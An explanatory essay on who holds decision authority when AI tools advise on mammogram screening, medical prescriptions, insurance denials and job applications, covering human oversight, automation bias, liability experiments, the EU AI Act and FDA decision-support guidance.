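# Who decides when AI advises: decision authority and human oversight in clinical care and hiring

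## Decision-support systems and the meaning of oversight

A decision-support system is software that produces a flag, score, ranking or recommendation to inform a decision about a person. Hospitals use them to look for signs of disease on scans, and employers use them to sort job applications. The usual assurance in both settings is that the software only advises and a human makes the final decision. That may well be formally true, but how much the assurance means in a given case depends on how much the software has already determined by the time a person looks, and on what that person can still see and change.

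The examples from here on are a tool that reads screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women who have no symptoms) and a tool that ranks job applications.

### From scan to recall, from CV to rejection

In Germany's breast screening programme, staff take two images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If they still suspect a problem after the conference, the programme recalls the woman for ultrasound or further imaging. If neither radiologist finds anything suspicious, she has no further tests until her next screening round.

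Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 sites in this programme that used Vara MG, a commercial AI system. The software makes a prediction for every examination. If it rates the images highly unsuspicious, it tags them "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If it rates them highly suspicious, it shows nothing at first, and the radiologist reads them unaided. An alert marking the suspect region appears only if she judges the images unsuspicious, and she then accepts or rejects it. The other reading, the conference and the recall follow the programme's ordinary rules.

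Radiologists at these sites did not always follow the software. At least one radiologist used it in 260,739 examinations. The alert appeared in 2,233 of them, and radiologists rejected it slightly more often than they accepted it. The 1,077 accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, though the other reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to a consensus conference despite the software's "normal" tag, and 20 of these turned out to be cancer cases.

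The hiring example is invented but ordinary. An employer advertises one post and receives 400 applications. The software extracts qualifications and past jobs from each CV, compares them with the job description and gives every applicant a score. A recruiter sees a list with the highest score at the top. She reads down to about number forty and stops, having found eight people worth interviewing. When she closes the vacancy, the software emails a rejection to everyone else.

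Nobody looks again at a woman's images after both radiologists clear them, or at a job application after the rejection arrives. By then two people have examined the woman's images, but it is possible that nobody has ever opened the applicant's CV.

### Authority, autonomy, oversight, accountability

So who rejected applicant 212? The question is hard to answer because "who decides" covers several different things.

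Decision authority is the power to issue the decision that takes effect. Formal authority is assigned by the rules, and the recruiter has it over all 400 applicants. Effective authority belongs to whoever's judgement determines the outcome. The recruiter had it for the forty applicants whose CVs she read, but the ranking determined the outcome for the other 360. If she reads every CV for the next vacancy before looking at the scores, she will have effective authority over all the applicants, even though the software, the rules and the number of automated steps are the same.

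Process autonomy is the number of steps before the decision that a system carries out, and chooses, without a person acting in between. It depends on how an organisation sets a product up, as the record of one mammography product, version 1.7.0 of Transpara, makes clear. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening programmes, most of them simulations on past scans, and this same version turns up in several:

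- At a Spanish clinic it displayed marks and scores to both radiologists while they read, and did nothing else.
- In MASAI, a Swedish trial, its score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a scan. No scan went unread.
- In a Danish simulation it cleared every scan that scored below 5 out of 10 and recalled every woman above a threshold close to 10. Two radiologists read only the scans in between.

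Radiologists in Spain and Sweden kept formal authority over recall, but in Sweden the software first determined how many of them would read each exam. The Danish simulation gave the software formal authority over recall at both ends of the scale.

One instruction in the Swedish trial shows how effective authority can shift even when formal authority does not. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk scores unless they saw an obvious false positive. They still made the decision, but recall became the default and they needed a reason to depart from it.

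*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. This met the trial's requirement that the AI group's rate be no worse by more than a set margin. AI-supported screening also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. These results measure how well the screening worked, which is a separate question from who holds the decision.

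Human oversight is supervision by a person who can understand, question, override and stop the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that it has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation must assign people to it and train them for it. They separate a task layer, where people and software do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In their example of a tool that detects bleeding on head scans, the radiologist who reviews the software's flags belongs to the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. The layers can overlap, since Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as exercising oversight in real time. One person can do both jobs, but problems arise when an organisation assumes that she is overseeing the software without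 having given her that job. For example, a recruiter working through a list of candidates to fill a post by Friday may not have been asked to check the software.

The recruiter also cannot detect some failures by reviewing one list at a time. If the ranking tool places older applicants slightly too low across fifty vacancies, no single list will reveal the pattern, but a colleague who compares results over several months could find it. The employer could add this comparison, or have someone read thirty CVs from the bottom of the rankings each month. Either check would improve oversight without changing the recruiter's authority or the software's autonomy.

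Accountability is the duty to justify a decision and bear its consequences. It can fall on someone who did not meaningfully make the decision. If applicant 212 complains, the recruiter may have to defend the rejection of a CV that she never saw. Her employer could instead make the head of personnel answerable for all rejections by ranking, which would move accountability without changing the process. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) repeats a warning that when organisations handle accountability badly, the person in the process becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure of the technology as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

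### In the loop and on the loop

A system is commonly said to have a human in the loop if no decision takes effect until a person acts on it, and a human on the loop if the system proceeds unless a supervising person intervenes. If the ranking tool drafts 360 rejections, the recruiter is in the loop when the drafts wait for her approval, and on the loop when they go out after 48 hours unless she objects. If she is ill that week and can't review them, all 360 rejections still go out when she is on the loop, whereas none do when her approval is required.

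Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend in-the-loop arrangements for medium- and high-risk systems and on-the-loop arrangements for low-risk ones. They also use "human in command" for ultimate authority over the system and its aims. Their recommendation is a sensible starting point, but putting a person in the loop does little to guarantee meaningful review, because a recruiter who approves all 360 drafts with one click still counts as in the loop.

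The label also doesn't show how much the system did before the click. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* when they graded AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions towards a goal. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and answer that it might depend on the kind of action being approved. Part of the difficulty comes from their definition of autonomy as the ability to implement decisions without human oversight. If autonomy and oversight are treated separately, the difficulty mostly goes away. Both agents have a human in the loop, and the one that tries several tools before asking has more process autonomy.

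A system can also run with nobody in the loop or on it. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every mammogram tagged "normal" had received that result without a radiologist reading it. By their estimate, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in mammograms tagged "normal" would have gone undetected at that screening. On these figures, removing human judgement from more than half of all examinations would have changed the average detection rate very little. The estimates call for caution because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment, and because the manufacturer's staff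 co-wrote the study.

### Grading automation by function

It is tempting to place every tool on one scale from manual to automatic, and an older ladder of ten levels, by Sheridan and Verplank, did much to make the habit popular. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can combine different levels. Applied to the two examples, the model gives roughly this:

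| Function | Mammogram tool at the German sites | Application-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Low: staff take the images | High: the software extracts data from each CV |
| Analysing it | High: the software rates every examination, and radiologists read it as well | High: the software scores every applicant, and the recruiter reads about forty CVs |
| Choosing | Low: radiologists settle who comes back | Middle: the recruiter picks, in an order that the software has set |
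| Acting | Low: the programme recalls the woman | High: the software sends the rejections |

A single scale of automation would give each system one grade and hide the places where a person can still catch a mistake. In one office, a recruiter might read and rank all the CVs while software sends the emails. In another, the software might do all the ranking while the recruiter writes the emails. Both might count as half automated, but a flawed scoring formula can decide who gets the job in the second office, while the first doesn't use one.

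Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do and can create new demands on them. The single scale also obscures this, because it implies that every step given to software is one less for a person to do. The German readings support their argument. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on untagged ones, but 99 seconds on those in the alert category, where they had the extra task of weighing the software's finding against their own.

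How well people perform that task depends partly on psychology. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's wrong output, or to overlook what the system missed, when checking would have revealed the error. A radiologist shows this bias if she overlooks a visible tumour because the worklist labels the scan "normal". A recruiter shows it if she takes a low score as proof that a CV is weak instead of spending a minute reading it.

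### Provider and deployer

The EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does more than any other law to turn these ideas into duties. Apart from its prohibitions, its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which it defines by product type and listed use. A July 2026 amendment postponed those requirements, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category.

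The Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. Vara would be the provider of the German mammogram tool, and the screening sites would be its deployers. In hiring, the firm that sells the ranking software is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds the software for its own use is both.

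For high-risk systems, *Article 14*, also in the European Commission's text, requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It thus treats autonomy and oversight as separate, and requires oversight to increase with autonomy. The provider must build the measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A provider can design an alert that appears only after a radiologist has formed her own view, but the clinic that employs her controls how much time she has for reading scans and how much authority she has to disagree with the result.

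## Who makes the final decision in clinical care

A hospital cannot let a mammogram tool decide by itself which women to recall just because the tool performs well. Licensing rules, malpractice law and device approvals generally assume that a clinician makes the decision, and they give clinicians strong reasons to keep making it.

### Why clinicians keep the decision

In most countries only a licensed person may diagnose a disease or prescribe a drug. A regulator grants the licence and can withdraw it after a complaint. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that for most practitioners "the lines of who does what in medicine are kind of sacred". His office is now testing a change to one of those lines, the use of AI for routine medication refills.

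In hospitals, a team often makes the decision. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in England and Wales. Specialists from several fields agree on a treatment with the patient, but each admitted patient also has a named consultant responsible for their care. Junior doctors and other specialists can still be liable for their own part. A consultant checks a junior doctor's recommendation largely by asking what the doctor's reasons are and what the doctor is unsure about. A risk score alone gives the consultant much less to question. Morgan and colleagues also warn that if software takes over the tasks junior doctors learn from, fewer of them may acquire the skill to oversee it.

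Malpractice law compares a doctor with other doctors. An American jury usually considers whether a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision. Courts in England and Wales use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, to decide whether a reasonable body of practitioners in the same field would support what the doctor did. Under either test, having followed the software's advice is a defence only if a competent colleague might also have relied on it. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article on the UK and Ireland, notes that courts have so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. Because clinicians are liable for the decision, they will usually want to make it themselves, which tends to keep both the decision and the liability with them.

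Device approvals also leave the final decision to physicians. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Transpara, the mammography product from the Spanish, Swedish and Danish studies, as a reading aid for physicians, who are not supposed to manage a patient based only on its analysis. An American clinic that let it mark scans as normal without a physician reading them, as the Danish simulation did, would be using it outside its cleared purpose and would struggle to defend itself if it missed a cancer.

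### Liability for following or rejecting AI advice

A malpractice claim requires harm to a patient, so the typical defendants will be doctors who followed wrong AI advice or rejected correct AI advice. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, which leaves few rulings to study, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to mock jurors.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, analysed answers from 1,356 US adults. Each read one version of a story in which a hospital's AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg) for a woman with ovarian cancer, and the physician accepts or rejects the advice. In every version, the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating implies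 less liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They wanted physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court itself appoints. The average ratings were:

| AI advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
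|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In this story the physician always made the wrong choice, either accepting incorrect advice or rejecting correct advice. All four groups still gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected correct advice to use the standard dose. When the system recommended the nonstandard dose, rejecting it did not clearly protect her. These results count against legal scholars' prediction that doctors would expose themselves to liability by following unorthodox AI advice.

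The experiment's results are weaker evidence that jurors punish physicians simply for disagreeing with software. A physician who rejects the standard dose in this scenario gives five times the usual amount on her own judgement, and jurors might well condemn that even if no software were involved. The experiment had no version without AI, so it can't show whether jurors were reacting to the unusual dose or to the disagreement with the software.

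Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overruling a correct alert, but not for agreeing with a wrong all-clear.

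Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, a third of these participants sided with the patient, compared with half of those who didn't know the rate.

The same research group then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects how people judge her liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleed on a scan that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version she read the scan only after seeing the flag, and in the other she read it both before and after. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan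 once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice.

This comparison doesn't show whether jurors give credit for the second reading or for the radiologist's unaided opinion. If they credit the unaided opinion, the German mammogram tool has a legal advantage as well as a clinical one, because its alert appears only after the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious.

Part of the difficulty predates AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that even jurors can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and that they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI alert in the patient's file makes the miss even harder to excuse, because it proves that the AI pointed out the abnormality to the radiologist at the time.

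Participants in these experiments read short summaries, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to the odds in a real trial. The direction of the results is fairly consistent, though, and it matters even before a trial. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement will count against them. If a radiologist accepts a false alert on a mammogram, the patient comes back for unnecessary tests, but a radiologist who rejects a correct alert may be sued. Radiologists can therefore keep all their formal authority and still find it safer to follow the software in doubtful cases.

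### Decision support that escapes device regulation

In the US, software for diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device, which brings it under FDA's oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from that category. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
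2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), guidance issued on 6 January and re-issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not legally binding, but developers can learn from it when to expect enforcement.

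The fourth condition bears most directly on who decides. FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how it works and how well it performed in testing. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its advice. FDA's reasons include automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure.

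The law requires that the software be intended to make a review possible. It does not require the doctor to do the review, so software does not become a device because she accepts every recommendation unread. Her review is especially important here because a doctor can receive exempt software without FDA having examined whether its advice is any good. At a March town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that the agency might ask for usability tests if it doubted that a product met the fourth condition, but had no specific recommendations for those tests. He also said that software built on a large language model could qualify if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations.

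FDA's examples make it possible to sort three tools:

| Tool | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads mammograms | Device | It analyses a medical image, so it fails condition 1 |
| Alarm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patient data | Device | It gives a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision, so it fails conditions 3 and 4 |
| Software that recommends one antibiotic on the basis of symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate | It gives a specific treatment output, so it fails condition 3, but it meets the others |

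Small changes to a tool can alter how it is regulated. The antibiotic tool would meet condition 3 outright if it offered a prioritised list of options. It would become a device under full oversight if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. The mammogram tool remains a device no matter how well it explains its output. But software that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation can receive the same leniency as the antibiotic tool, if the radiologist reviews and finalises the draft.

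That leniency is the main change in the January revision. Under the 2022 version, software was a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list, or a risk score for a specific disease (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). FDA still holds that a single specific answer fails condition 3, but it has now chosen not to enforce the rules where only one answer is clinically appropriate. FDA's examples include a score for the long-term risk of heart disease. A prediction of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours stays under oversight because the doctor would have too little time to examine the prediction.

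FDA also began considering urgency under condition 4 instead of condition 3, broadened what counts as medical information, and accepted less detailed explanations of how an algorithm works. Congress did not change the four conditions.

Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, welcome parts of this, but they point out that FDA did not ask for public comment and wonder whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate", the phrase on which the whole policy depends. For now, the developer largely judges whether only one antibiotic is appropriate, and a doctor who is shown one only has to agree with it instead of comparing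 five.

### Software that issues the result

In a few cases, regulators have let software issue a result that no clinician has checked, or have agreed on a path towards allowing this.

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018 for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. Primary care staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months. Nobody at the clinic has to interpret the photographs. A person takes over when the result is positive or the images are too poor to analyse, and patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss should go straight to a specialist.

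In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) compared the software's results with expert readings of more detailed images for 900 patients at ten US clinics. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both figures beat the targets set in advance, but the software still cleared about one in eight patients who had more than mild disease. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, which is a reason to want independent results as well.

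The case for accepting such errors is that many patients never reach a specialist. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Most participants were younger than the FDA authorisation covers, and the trial measured whether they were examined, not whether their sight was saved.

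The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has asked the same of all developers of autonomous medical AI since 2019. The rule is sensible because a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph cannot catch the system's errors. She would still be responsible for failing to pass on a positive result.

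ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European certification since 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. All others go to a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It would have cleared 130 of them, of which 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. It would have left 99.1% of all abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, while the radiologists' original reports had identified about 72% of them as abnormal.

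The reduction in X-rays for radiologists to read was modest, about 8.5% of the total, partly because most of these hospital patients had something wrong. The study also did not test what happens once radiologists stop seeing the cleared images. If ChestLink clears an X-ray that shows a tumour, no radiologist will have read it, and the patient would have to bring a claim against the hospital or the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and should make it easier to bring a claim against the manufacturer.

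Doctronic, a US company, has an agreement with Utah to renew prescriptions by AI. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. The agreement runs for 12 months. The parties signed it in late 2025, according to Drug Topics (2026).

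The software may renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It must ask about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It must pass a case to a physician if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any time.

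Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases:

- In phase one a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- In phase two a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software has issued it.
- In phase three clinicians check a random sample.

In phase one, the physician reviews renewals before patients receive the pills. In phase two, she can correct a mistake, but the patient may already have the pills. In phase three, she would never see most renewals.

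The letter containing this plan was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, who had asked the state to suspend the pilot. Utah refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. This reason addresses the concern about current patients but barely addresses phases two and three, which made the pilot controversial.

Few results have been published. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, reports that the pilot was still in phase one. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians and the software disagreed, Doctronic had rated the cases as ranging from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards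 made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. Its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether the software should be required to access a patient's existing health records.

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), and its monthly reports to the state must include agreement rates. But a physician who approves a renewal that the software has already drafted is not giving an independent opinion. If she tends to accept what she sees, the agreement rate will rise without the software being any better. A sample of requests that physicians decide before they see the software's answer would be a much stronger basis for moving to phase two.

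The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Harmed patients keep all their legal remedies against Doctronic, which must also cover claims against the state offices involved. The agreement leaves federal law in force, which could matter because FDA guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and a state cannot waive that classification.

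### Insurers' coverage decisions

Insurers also use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether to pay for it. If a patient can't afford the treatment herself, a denial may prevent her from getting it.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers can still use software to approve requests, so the restriction applies only to adverse decisions, where an error could leave a patient without needed care.

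Supporters of the rule argue that medical necessity depends on the individual, and that a prediction based on similar patients can miss what makes this patient different. An insurer also saves money on every denial, and many patients never appeal, so wrong denials are less likely to come to light than wrong approvals. In a Minnesota lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege the kind of harm that supporters fear, claiming that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off older patients' nursing care against their doctors' advice. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. The case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which federal law governs and SB 1120 does not cover.

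UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict only helps staff and families plan care, and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Insurers in general say that such laws restate what they already do. In June 2025 their trade association, AHIP, announced that participating insurers would continue to have medical professionals review every request denied for clinical reasons, and described this as an existing standard. It also promised that by 2027 insurers would issue at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time, which would be hard to do without automation.

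The insurers have a point about speed, and SB 1120 leaves room for it by allowing automatic approvals. Their assurance about clinicians is less convincing. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests. Cigna answered that the system used simple sorting, not AI, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had received care. Still, a licensed physician signed each denial. SB 1120 requires the reviewing physician to consider the patient's circumstances but sets no minimum time for doing so. To check whether the physician did, a regulator will need the insurer's records of how long each review took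 and how often the physician disagreed with the software.

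## Who makes the final decision in hiring

No rule comparable to medical licensing reserves hiring decisions for a particular profession, and a recruiter doesn't owe an applicant the duty of care that a radiologist owes a patient. Employers are therefore much freer than hospitals to choose how much of the work to give to software, although discrimination law limits their reasons for rejecting an applicant and some places regulate automated rejections.

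Most employers still have a person choose whom to hire, but by then nearly all the applicants have been eliminated, and software may have determined which ones.

### The hiring sequence

Hiring usually has six stages, though employers combine or reorder some of them. The table describes a typical large employer that uses software in the early stages.

| Stage | Who can exclude an applicant | Does a person see it happen? |
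|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The employer chooses where to advertise, and a platform's software may choose which users see the advert | No. People who never see the advert leave no application behind |
| Eligibility questions | The employer sets the requirements, and software rejects anyone whose answers fall short | Rarely, unless someone checks the rejections |
| Ranking | The software sets the order, and the recruiter chooses where to stop reading | Only for the files she opens |
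| Assessment | Software or human assessors score a test or recorded interview, and the employer sets the pass mark | Sometimes, depending on who does the scoring |
| Interview | The recruiter or the manager with the vacancy | Yes, unless software conducts the interview |
| Offer | The manager with the vacancy | Yes |

The employer has formal authority at every stage of hiring. But a human is most likely to look at a rejection in the last stage, when only a handful of applicants are left, and least likely in the first, when the employer rejects most of them.

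Eligibility questions seem the least troubling use of software because the employer has written the rule. If the job requires a driving licence, a program can reject people without one as well as a recruiter can, but it can still get the facts wrong. Jill Hughes, one of the applicants now suing the software company Workday, says she was told in some rejections that she lacked a minimum requirement she actually met, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. A recruiter reading her CV might have noticed such a mistake.

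At the ranking stage, nobody formally rejects anyone until the vacancy closes. The recruiter stops reading partway down the list, so she can't give a reason for turning down the applicant in 400th place.

### What the recruiter never sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are qualified. Software ranks them all, and the recruiter opens the top 50 files, 30 of which come from qualified applicants. She arranges some interviews, a manager hires one person, and everyone else receives a rejection.

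The recruiter stopped after the top 50 files in the ranking, so no person saw the other 950, including 70 from qualified applicants. The manager decided whom to hire, but the ranking and the recruiter's cutoff had already removed seven in ten of the qualified applicants.

From the employer's point of view, the tool has worked well. If the recruiter had opened 50 files at random, she would have found about five qualified applicants instead of 30. The employer needed only one, so it has little reason to look for the other 70 qualified applicants.

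Her override rate won't reveal the qualified applicants in the unread files either. If she turns down the 20 unqualified applicants in the top 50, she has overridden 40% of the software's recommendations, and an auditor might take this as a sign of healthy independence. But the rate would be 40% whether the unread files held 70 qualified applicants or none, because she could disagree only about the applicants the software put in front of her.

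The only way to learn about the 950 is to read some of their applications. A random sample of 50 would contain three or four qualified applicants on average and would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one. Reading the sample would double the recruiter's reading, but an employer with many vacancies could do this for one vacancy in ten and still learn a good deal.

The same sample could help uncover discrimination if the employer repeated it often enough. Suppose half of the 100 qualified applicants are over forty, but only 9 of the 30 qualified applicants in the top 50 are. Even if the recruiter treated all 30 fairly, she would have read the files of 18% of the older qualified applicants and 42% of the younger ones.

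Recruiters left applications unread long before they had AI. If this recruiter had read the files in order of arrival, she would still have left 950 unread and would probably have found fewer good candidates. It is therefore unrealistic to compare the software with a recruiter who reads everything. But when selection is random, an applicant gets a new chance with each application. If recruiters open one file in twenty at random, someone who applies for 100 jobs can expect about five applications to be read. If all 100 employers use software that marks down the same feature of his CV, nobody may read any of them.

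### One tool in three positions

How much of a hiring decision a tool determines also depends on where in the process the employer uses it. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a municipality that was considering a commercial recruitment tool, and maps who makes each hiring decision and what information that person has at the time. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment.

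The tool's chatbot asks each candidate a set of questions and records the answers. A separate component scores each answer, and the software combines the scores into a ranking. The recruiter can open a candidate's file and see every answer with its score, which is more than many systems offer. But she can't change a score or see whether software or an outsourced human assessor produced it.

She can pick someone from further down the list, but she cannot correct the ranking. Brännström and colleagues point out that disagreeing with the tool takes much more work than accepting its answer, and that this encourages automation bias, especially when she has many candidates to get through.

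For jobs with many applicants, the municipality already had a process of its own. After an initial screening, candidates recorded a video interview, recruiters assessed it, and the recruiters then matched candidates to suitable vacancies. The manager with the vacancy held the formal decision but took part only at the beginning and the end. The researchers modelled three ways of adding the tool:

- As a filter, it screens candidates before the videos. The municipality then discards the scores, and recruiters carry on as before.
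- Alongside the recruiters, it screens candidates and also supplies a score for them to consider with their own assessment of the video. No rule says how much weight each should have.
- As a replacement, it takes over both the screening and the video interview. Recruiters make their selection from its shortlist.

The third arrangement gives the tool the most authority. Recruiters still make the final selection, but they no longer have the videos, which were their main independent evidence for disagreeing with it. In the second arrangement, recruiters have more information than before, but if a recruiter rejects someone whose video she liked and whose score was low, it may be impossible to determine afterwards why.

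Brännström and colleagues treat the filter as the minimal option because its scores can't influence later steps. This is true for candidates who get through, but no recruiter will ever watch the videos of those who don't, so for them the filter is as final as the full replacement. The filter may keep some borderline candidates with strong scores, but someone would have to review the excluded candidates to know whether it had kept the right ones.

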